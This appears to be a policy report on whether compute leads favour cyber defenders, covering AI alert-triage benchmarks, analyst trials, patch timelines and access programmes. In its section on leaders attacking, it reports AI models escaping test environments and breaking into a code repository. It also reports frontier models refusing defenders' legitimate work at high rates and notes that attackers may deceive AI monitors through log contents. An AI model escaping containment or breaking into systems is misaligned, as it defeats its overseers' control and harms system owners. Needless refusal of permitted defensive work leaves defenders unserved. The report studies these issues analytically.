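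Real attacks also made up an unrealistically high share of the alerts, at 18%. The published scores imply that AIDA raised about 12 false alarms on 1,022 harmless alerts and the simplest design about one. Suppose a company has 10,000 alerts a day, five of them real attacks. At those rates, the simplest design would find about three of the attacks and raise about 10 false alarms, while AIDA would find nearly all five and raise about 120 (own arithmetic). A team of two might prefer the simplest design because it would have fewer false alarms to check.

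Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026) tested agents on longer investigations in *LEGION*, hiding attacks among hundreds of thousands of events from simulated companies. The agents found 82 to 88% of the signs of each attack, such as addresses the intruder had used, but 28 to 39% of the signs they reported were wrong. The researchers work for Legion Security, a security vendor.

In LEGION, tripling the number of events lowered the share of attack signs that one agent found only slightly, from 88% to 86%. The agent searched a database and read only what its searches returned, so its work didn't grow in proportion to the logs. But the agents always started from an alert, so the test doesn't show how well they would notice an attack that raised none.

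Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026), in *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, set that harder task, asking models to find malicious events in raw Windows logs with no hints. No model passed, according to TechIntelPro's *Simbian Benchmark Finds Frontier LLMs Fail at Cyber Defense Out-of-the-Box* (2026), a press release from Simbian, the security company behind the test. Simbian sells AI for this work, so it benefits when general-purpose models look inadequate.

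### Does a larger budget help?

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) compare attack and defense most directly, in *Beyond Success Rate*. They tested the same models on hacking challenges and on questions about two recorded intrusions, which the models had to answer by searching logs. The researchers then recalculated the scores, counting any attempt that cost more than $0.80 as a failure.

| Model | Hacking, up to $0.80 | Hacking, full budget | Investigation, up to $0.80 | Investigation, full budget |
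|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.9% | 43.9% | 73.8% | 77.8% |

Opus and DeepSeek V4 Flash clearly improved at hacking with the larger budget, while only GPT-5.5 clearly improved at investigation. DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't have improved at hacking, because its full budget for that task was only $0.75. The comparison covers few models, but it is evidence against the claim that defense has more use for compute than attack.

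Kassianik and colleagues think extra money spent on an investigation often goes to searches made after the agent has already missed the important clue. DeepSeek V4 Flash made over seven times as many searches and other tool calls as Opus but scored much lower. Memorization may also hide some of the benefit of a larger budget. The questions have been public for years, and Opus scored 50% without seeing any logs.

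These investigations were cheap, costing 31 to 77 cents per question for the models in the main comparison (this report's calculation), excluding log storage and people's time. A human analyst has about one to five minutes per alert, according to *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025). At $60 an hour, that time costs $1 to $5. A quick check by an agent, using 5,000 tokens at $4 per million tokens, costs about 2 cents.

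### What happens when people work with the agents?

For the last four months of the fieldwork, the university's analysts had an AI companion that gathered the evidence for an alert and drafted a report. Banstola and colleagues estimate that it saved the heaviest users 30 to 50% of the time analysts said the work took by hand. The whole system ran on one machine in the security center, usually with an open-weight model of 30 billion parameters.

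Analysts reused at least part of the companion's text in 91% of 108 reports but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. Many disagreements came from the analysts' local knowledge. The companion gave uncertain verdicts on alerts for a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet, but the analysts knew that students often set this up. A stronger model couldn't have worked that out from a single alert, although a defender could write such facts down for it. Nobody independently checked the analysts' decisions, so the study is better evidence of time saved than of accuracy.

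*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a trial in which Microsoft tested its own AI agent for sorting reported emails. Of the 167 analysts, some worked with the agent and a control group worked alone. Those with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. The figure fell to 3.1 if the agent was right less often and more of the emails were malicious. Most of the gain came from not showing people the emails that the agent considered harmless.

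To test what happens when the agent is wrong, the researchers also gave some malicious emails a false verdict of harmless. Analysts who saw the verdict missed 46% of these emails, while analysts without the agent missed 17%. People tend to believe an AI filter, so having them check the emails it has dismissed is a much weaker safeguard than it appears.

### What advantages do defenders have after a break-in?

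An attacker needs only one success to get into a network, but must then avoid detection at every step. AISI's simulated attack took 32 steps on a network with no defenders. If monitoring had a 5% chance of detecting each step, independently of the others, it would detect at least one of the 32 about 81% of the time. At 10% per step, the figure would be 97%, and at 1% only 28% (own arithmetic). A small improvement in monitoring can therefore make a long attack much riskier for the attacker.

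Defenders also control the environment, so they can set up decoys, such as a fake server or an account that no employee has any reason to use. Almost any activity on a decoy is suspicious, so monitoring decoys avoids most false alarms and needs hardly any compute. If 4 of a network's 20 machines are decoys and an intruder explores 5 machines at random, the intruder has a 72% chance of touching at least one decoy (own arithmetic). An intruder who can recognize decoys would be more likely to avoid them.

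Defenders can also slow an intruder down. Lohn suggests holding suspicious actions, such as encrypting a disk or transferring a large file, until a person approves them. Defenders also share what they learn, so when one company identifies a new attack technique, others can add its signature to their own software, often automatically. One intensive investigation can then protect thousands of networks, each of which needs little compute to check for the signature.

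### What can't monitoring see?

A model can't investigate events that nobody recorded. Some devices keep no logs, and many organizations delete logs after a while or store only a sample. More storage would preserve more evidence, but models can miss evidence that was kept. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on reconstructed attacks and varied which logs were available. On average, the models gathered enough evidence for 44% of the attackers' actions that the available logs could reveal.

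Privacy limits where a defender can use compute. Logs contain names, addresses and details of what people do at work, and some organizations can't legally send them to an outside company. The university avoided the problem by running its model locally. A defender who does this can't easily use the best closed models or borrow spare computing power.

An intruder can also influence what the model reads, because file names and the text of emails can end up in the logs. Lohn warns that attackers may be able to hide by deceiving AI systems, and that more capable systems have historically been harder to secure.

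### Should software respond by itself?

If a person must approve every response, an intruder can keep working until the approval comes. Automatic response removes that delay but makes false alarms much more disruptive. In the example with 10,000 alerts a day, a system with AIDA's error rate that disconnected a computer after every alarm would wrongly disconnect up to 120 computers a day to stop five real threats. In a hospital, those disconnections could do more harm than many intruders would.

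Lohn gives stopping programs, wiping a device and shutting down a service as examples of risky automatic actions. An attacker who can fool the defensive system could use it to cause the damage. The university's companion could only read data, so a mistake only wasted an investigation. Temporary measures are a reasonable compromise, because a wrongly delayed file transfer can continue a few minutes later, while the data on a wiped disk may be lost for good.

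### Do faster attacks require more compute?

GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break into AISI's hardened network. An attack that fast could begin after a company's analysts go home on Friday and finish before they return on Monday. Many small organizations, unlike large ones, don't have staff working around the clock, so they would gain the most from agents that investigate alerts at night.

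Faster attackers force defenders to respond sooner, which raises the peak capacity they need but requires few extra tokens. Suppose the large company's agents take five minutes for each of its 100,000 daily alerts. It would need about 350 agents running at once to keep up, and perhaps 1,000 if the busiest hour brings three times the usual number of alerts (own arithmetic). If alerts could wait overnight, the company could manage with fewer agents but would use the same total number of tokens.

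More frequent attacks hardly change the total either. If there were a hundred times as many, the billion daily events would include 1,000 malicious ones instead of 10, and the filter would process almost as much data as before. A larger share of the alarms would be real.

Attackers could add more to the defender's costs by deliberately setting off false alarms. Investigating a million of them at 2 cents each would cost about $20,000, and an attacker might be able to cause them with a simple script. The defender could group similar alerts and investigate one from each group, at least until the attacker varied the alerts enough to look unrelated.

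People are a harder limit, because an analyst who has to approve a response can't work a hundred times faster. Delays give the analyst more time. CSET, the Georgetown University research center where Lohn works, says in its summary of his paper that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers if they impose such delays and keep up with new flaws and tactics, but that this is "far from guaranteed". Delays also slow down everyone else on the network, so a company has to decide how long its employees should wait for a large file.

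## When does a frontier compute lead help defenders more than attackers?

A company can use its compute to monitor its own network. A company or government with far more compute than its rivals might also be able to protect other people. Pilz and colleagues explain how that might work, and Withers explains why it might cost too much.

### Why might the leader stay ahead?

Training a model to a given level costs less each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A developer who keeps spending the same amount also gets a better model each year, which they call the performance effect. A dangerous skill therefore spreads to smaller developers, but by then the biggest spenders have better models and may be able to use them to defend against it.

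Their figures give a rough idea of the delay. Computation per dollar of chips has doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for a standard image-recognition test every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost of a given result about every six and a half months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would reach the leader's present level in about 22 months, and one with a hundredth would take a little over three and a half years (own arithmetic). Language models have spread much faster than that, partly because people with small budgets can download an open-weight model instead of training their own.

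The performance effect stops helping the leader when a task has a ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so even a rich company can't build a much better digit reader than a student can. Pilz and his coauthors expect smaller developers to catch up in such fields. They think leaders could still keep a substantial advantage by running more copies of their models, but only if the skill doesn't strongly favor attackers. They warn that even a very capable protein model might not easily find cures for toxins that a somewhat weaker model had designed.

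### What do the two accounts disagree about?

Withers points out that ordinary security software costs almost nothing to run on one more machine. An AI agent, by contrast, uses inference compute on every program or network it examines, so the defender's costs grow with the attack surface, while attackers pay only for the part they choose to target. Automated defense could then be too expensive to use everywhere, like defense by human experts.

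He thinks, however, that AI currently tends to help defenders slightly more than attackers. He says he gives more space to the case that it favors attackers because that outcome would be so destabilizing, not because the evidence for it is stronger. The cost problem depends on how much the best tools keep improving with more inference, and it matters most when attackers are motivated and well funded. He also says the price of a given level of capability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, although developers still launch their best models at tens of dollars per million output tokens.

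The disagreement depends on whether searching one program for longer eventually stops turning up new vulnerabilities. If it does, a leader with enough copies of its model can reach that point on every program. Withers thinks searches will probably keep finding them for now, because complex software has an effectively inexhaustible number of vulnerabilities.

Suppose a defender has 10,000 programs and the attacker will spend their whole budget on one of them. The defender doesn't know which one, so it has to match that spending on all 10,000, unless a search stops being useful after $5,000. Matching the attacker is the least the defender needs, since an equal search can still miss flaws. The table shows what it would cost (own arithmetic, with invented figures):

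| Does a longer search keep finding flaws? | Attacker has $100,000 | Attacker has $1 million | Attacker has $100,000 and inference is ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, always | $1 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| No, it stops being useful after $5,000 | $50 million | $50 million | $5 million |

In the first row, cheaper inference lets both sides search ten times as much, so the defender still needs 10,000 times the attacker's budget. In the second row, the attacker's budget doesn't matter, and falling prices soon make full coverage cheap.

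Real programs seem to fall into both rows. Curl, which has been heavily audited, may be close to the second row. Windows kernel code seems to belong in the first, because the strongest model that searched it was still finding new bugs when its budget ran out. A program can also move back to the first row when a better model appears.

### An earlier start

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the period before a dangerous ability spreads an adaptation buffer. She distinguishes policies that track the most advanced models from policies that try to keep one fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from everyone. Containing a fixed ability gets steadily harder, because a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later. She would therefore use the buffer to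 prepare for the ability to spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) makes a similar argument and adds that restrictions on models also block beneficial uses.

In Toner's view, developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping their newest models private for a while, and researchers can lengthen it by predicting earlier which dangerous abilities are coming. She sees the use of frontier models against weaker ones as only part of the strategy, and many of the preparations she lists need little or no AI, such as training the operators of critical infrastructure and stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic.

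Defenders may have little time to use a frontier lead. Suppose an open-weight model matches a new closed model after five months, close to the measured capability lag. Defenders get the closed model on the first day, spend two months finding flaws and then three months repairing them. They finish just as attackers get the same ability. If the lag were four months, they would finish a month late.

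Extra compute shortens only the search. If the work divides perfectly, ten times as many copies finish the search in six days instead of two months, which gives the defenders almost two months to spare. Another tenfold increase saves only about five more days. They could gain nearly as much with no extra compute by starting repairs as soon as they find the first flaws.

Users also have to install the repairs. If developers publish them at a steady rate over the last three months, and a fixed share of the remaining machines receives each one every day, many installations are still missing when the attackers catch up (own arithmetic):

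| Average time to install a repair | Share of installations still missing after five months |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 8% |
| 75 days | 58% |
| 491 days, the reported average in US health care | 91% |

A head start keeps attackers from exploiting a flaw only while they have neither a model good enough to find it nor a repair to study. Once a repair is published, that protection can end within days, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed.

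### Have defenders used the time they had?

The clearest case began in April, when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies. An open-weight model six to seven months behind would reach Mythos Preview's level in October or November. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in the first month, but by early November open-source maintainers had patched only about 12% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic reported to them. The head start was long enough for Mozilla, which has paid engineers, but much too short for many volunteer projects.

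Nobody seems to have measured how well hospitals, utilities or other users of this software spent those months. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, expect much of such time to be wasted unless governments organize the work. They compare restricted access to China's Covid-19 policy, which kept the virus out for about two years. But China's vaccines were weaker than Western ones and many old people didn't take them, so a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended.

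Ee and Kraprayoon propose that governments first choose which defenders to help, starting with energy, water, transport and communications. Governments would then pay to turn general models into tools that a water company can use safely, and finally send engineers to install them. The US health agency ARPA-H is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospitals. Ee and Kraprayoon support their proposal with analogies and examples, so it isn't clear how much faster a hospital with this help would patch its systems.

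Toner acknowledges that the strategy could fail because the buffer might be too short or several threats might arrive at once. She also worries that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes already public models much better at hacking. Nobody could withdraw those models, and defenders may have planned for the threat to arrive later.

### More copies

A lead in compute protects people only if someone assigns the compute to defense. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to helping defenders of essential services, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* reports that the commitment consists of credits, access and training rather than cash. The intended users include electricity companies, local governments, nonprofits and open-source maintainers.

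How far $1 billion goes depends on the job. If all of it paid for inference at the prices used earlier, it could cover any one of these (own arithmetic):

| Defensive work | What $1 billion would buy |
|---|---|
| Audits of a billion lines of code, at $8.5 million each | about 118 audits |
| A year of monitoring at large companies, with fixed rules choosing what a strong model investigates | about 1,400 companies |
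| The same, with a cheap model reading every event first | about 125 companies |
| The same, with a strong model reading every event | 3 companies |

OpenAI's commitment is large for searching code but small for the most thorough kind of monitoring. Searching is limited much more by repairs, so most of those 118 audits would only lengthen the maintainers' repair queue.

Few published figures show how much compute defenders use. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month for cyber defense. That would cost roughly $255,000 a month at the price AISI calculated for long runs of Opus 4.6, about 85 cents per million tokens. The large company in the monitoring example produces about 300 billion tokens of logs in a day and a half (own arithmetic). Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*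 reports that Dylan Browne, the head of NATO's communications agency, said the alliance would study its token use and costs as it expands the work. Even a rich military alliance therefore seems to be in the early stages of working out how much compute its defense needs.

According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, an OpenAI researcher told reporters that the company was using "a significant amount" of its frontier compute to find and fix flaws in open-source software for free. That is encouraging but hard to evaluate without a number. The one project with a known price, the search of the Linux kernel, cost about 0.1% of the $1 billion commitment.

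Falling token prices also make more victims worth attacking. In the simple economic model that Murphy and Stone describe, criminals attack only if they expect to earn more than they spend. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a 1% chance of producing a $20,000 ransom, for an average return of $200. Criminals would have no reason to attack if it cost them $500, but many would if the cost fell to $50. Protection gets cheaper too, but that doesn't help a firm that still doesn't buy it.

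Fear of arrest has also discouraged attackers. Murphy and Stone expect AI to reduce this fear, because investigators often identify hackers by their working hours, habits and reused code. An AI agent can work at any hour and write new code each time.

### A better model

Suppose a defender's model finds 95% of the flaws that an attacker's weaker model can find. If the attacker finds 20 flaws, the chance that the defender has missed at least one is still 64%. If the defender's model finds 99.5%, the chance is about 10% (own arithmetic, treating each flaw as independent).

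Withers therefore thinks it matters whether stronger models consistently find everything that weaker ones do. If they do, the leader can share its older tools widely without much risk. Otherwise, an opponent could use a weaker model to find flaws that the leader's models routinely overlook. The unpublished flaw behind GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks may be such a case, unless Mozilla had already found it but not yet fixed it.

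Defenders also need permission to use the better model. OpenAI's program for them, Daybreak, has several levels of access. This is how OpenAI and The Vanguard USA describe them:

| Access | Models | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | general models, including Astra, with normal safeguards | reviewing and patching code, planning defenses |
| Daybreak Blue | general models such as GPT-6 Sol, with fewer refusals | verified defensive work |
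| Daybreak Red | advanced or unreleased models | attacking systems with permission, to test them |

On 5 November OpenAI opened its newest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of Red customers. OpenAI says the model beats Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. Users must meet extra identity and account security requirements, and OpenAI monitors the model for rule-breaking.

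The restrictions exist because a model that can build exploits for a tester can also build them for a thief who has taken over the tester's account. But they also reduce the defenders' lead. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from frontier models in August. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue still leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. For those researchers, the relevant lead is the gap between the best model that will answer them and the best one that will answer an attacker.

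A security team also needs access from OpenAI or Anthropic on the first day to use the whole buffer, because a team that has to wait for an open-weight model gets the ability at the same time as criminals.

TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that, to reach more people, OpenAI lets approved security companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco build its cyber abilities into their own products, so their customers benefit without applying. OpenAI has also added tools that prepare patches and test whether they stop an attack, though engineers still review the patches, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026). These tools apply the better model to repair, where defenders are short of time.

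### Who has the lead, and who needs protection?

The companies with the most compute are mostly not the ones with the weakest security. Murphy and Stone call the weakest "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software and have few security staff. Their main example is Equifax, a credit agency that lost records on about 148 million Americans in 2017.

A more powerful search for software flaws wouldn't have helped Equifax, because somebody had already found the flaw and written the repair. Equifax learned of the serious flaw and its repair in March and patched most systems within days, but missed an old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May, and Equifax took another 76 days to notice. An audit years earlier had recommended automated patching and a complete inventory of the company's machines, but Equifax hadn't done either. An AI agent that kept such an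 inventory might have helped, and would probably have needed little compute.

Murphy and Stone think such organizations will benefit when their suppliers write safer code. They are less hopeful about monitoring and inventories, because every company's systems are different and someone has to fit the tools to each one. If many firms wait until after a wave of attacks to hire security staff, there may not be enough trained people.

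Firms also don't pay for most of the harm they let happen. Equifax's settlement provided at least $380 million for the people affected, about $2.60 for each person whose records were stolen (own arithmetic). The WannaCry attack, also in 2017, caused more than $4 billion in losses and earned the attackers about $250,000. So neither the attacked firm's costs nor the attacker's income shows how much protection would be worth to everyone else.

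Pilz and colleagues expect that large compute investors may not build defenses for others on their own initiative, so governments may have to hire them. The need for permission is another obstacle. Protecting a hospital's network from outside might require access to patient data and authority to disconnect machines without asking, and protecting people from AI-written manipulation might mean reading their private messages. A government with enough compute could still decide that such protection is too intrusive.

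Credits don't remove these obstacles. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that a hospital or utility needs staff who can supervise a new tool without disrupting the organization's work. They also think security companies have little incentive to build products for small, varied customers with little money.

Defenders' ties to the leading companies matter too. Ee and Kraprayoon note that most of the first companies in Anthropic's Project Glasswing were large and American. OpenAI has given its cyber models to the European Union's cyber agency, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry. These are all partners of the United States, and most are rich. OpenAI describes its $1 billion commitment as global, so poorer countries may get some of it.

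A clinic in a country with no such access still benefits when an American company repairs software the clinic uses, provided it installs the update. In the European agencies' own review of 27 software projects, maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed, and every user of that software can benefit from the repairs. But if a NATO team monitors NATO's networks more closely, the clinic is no safer unless the team shares what it learns about an attacker's methods.

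### What if the attacker is a state?

The argument that a compute lead favors defenders is strongest when the attackers are individuals or small groups. Pilz and colleagues say the gap is much smaller against an authoritarian state, which can train models close to the frontier. Such a state can also try to steal the best models. Withers notes that a leading model fits into a few terabytes, and that Anthropic has acknowledged its security can't yet withstand the most advanced state hackers. A successful theft would end the leader's advantage in model quality and its head start, leaving it only with more chips.

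Here too, an attacker can cancel out the leader's advantage by concentrating on a few targets. If the leader spreads its compute evenly across its systems, a state with a tenth as much compute that attacks only 1% of those systems has ten times as much as the leader for each one it attacks. If the leader correctly guesses which 1% will be attacked and moves half of its compute there, it has five times as much as the attacker for each of those systems (own arithmetic).

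Some states' targets are easier to predict than others'. Withers says Chinese hackers have gained access to US infrastructure so that they could disrupt it in a crisis, which makes power, water and military systems likely targets. A spy who might want any company's research is much harder to anticipate. Ee and Kraprayoon also say defenders should consider how long a system takes to recover. Operators may be able to restart a well-protected power grid within hours, but a damaged water plant could be out of use for days.

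Speed may matter more than compute in a war. Withers argues that sophisticated cyberattacks have needed months of preparation, which helps explain why Russia's played only a modest role in its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If AI cuts the preparation to hours, a state could time an attack to fit a military operation, and defenders would have to respond before their leaders could negotiate. Withers also warns that a country halfway through replacing its defenses may be unusually vulnerable, which could tempt an opponent to attack early.

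The leader can try to limit its rivals' compute. Withers supports the US restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, and argues that the growing importance of inference doesn't weaken the case for them. Such controls make it more expensive for a state to run many copies of a model, but they do nothing to stop a criminal who needs only one copy.

### What if the leader uses its compute to attack?

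The same models and chips can search other countries' software for flaws to exploit. US Cyber Command's 2018 strategy calls for a constant presence inside adversaries' networks to disrupt attacks before they reach American targets. Withers acknowledges that better defenses worldwide may make such operations harder, though he expects the United States to keep its offensive edge. A government that wants to enter foreign networks therefore has a reason to leave some flaws unrepaired.

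Keeping software flaws secret has already caused serious harm. Murphy and Stone recount that the US National Security Agency had the skill to find a flaw in Microsoft Windows, but kept it secret for years for its own use and may have exploited it. Hackers then obtained the agency's exploit and leaked it. The agency warned Microsoft, which released a repair, but two months later the WannaCry attack used the flaw against hundreds of thousands of computers that had not been updated.

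A leader's models can also attack without anyone telling them to. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from test environments and broke into part of a major online code repository, according to The Vanguard USA. Pilz and colleagues had warned that a model that is hard to control is also hard to use for defense. If a developer slows down to make its models safer, its lead over less cautious rivals shrinks. OpenAI accepted some of that loss in August, when it delayed releasing Astra after tests revealed critical hacking abilities, as Axios reports.

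### Under what conditions does a lead protect people?

For a lead in compute to help defenders more than attackers, several things have to be true together:

- Either the search reaches a point where attackers can find nothing more, or the defender can outspend the attacker on every target the attacker might choose.
- Defenders find, repair and install faster than the ability spreads, and a published repair doesn't expose too many people who haven't installed it.
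- The people who need the better model can get it, and it doesn't refuse their work.
- Whoever owns the compute wants to protect others, or someone pays them to.
- The attacker doesn't have comparable compute, or the defender knows which targets to concentrate on.

A browser company such as Mozilla comes closest to meeting all of these conditions. It has paid engineers and access to leading models, and it can send a repair to its users within days. It protects only a few programs, so it can search each one thoroughly without having to spend much more than its attackers do. Extra compute is likely to help it find flaws that its engineers can fix.

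A small hospital might meet only the last condition, and only against ordinary criminals. Even if it received free credits, it could still have nobody to investigate the alerts, its supplier might no longer update its scanners, and a year's worth of repairs might be waiting for someone to test them. Its safety depends much more on whether other people write secure software, replace its old machines and help it install updates than on how much compute the leading country has.
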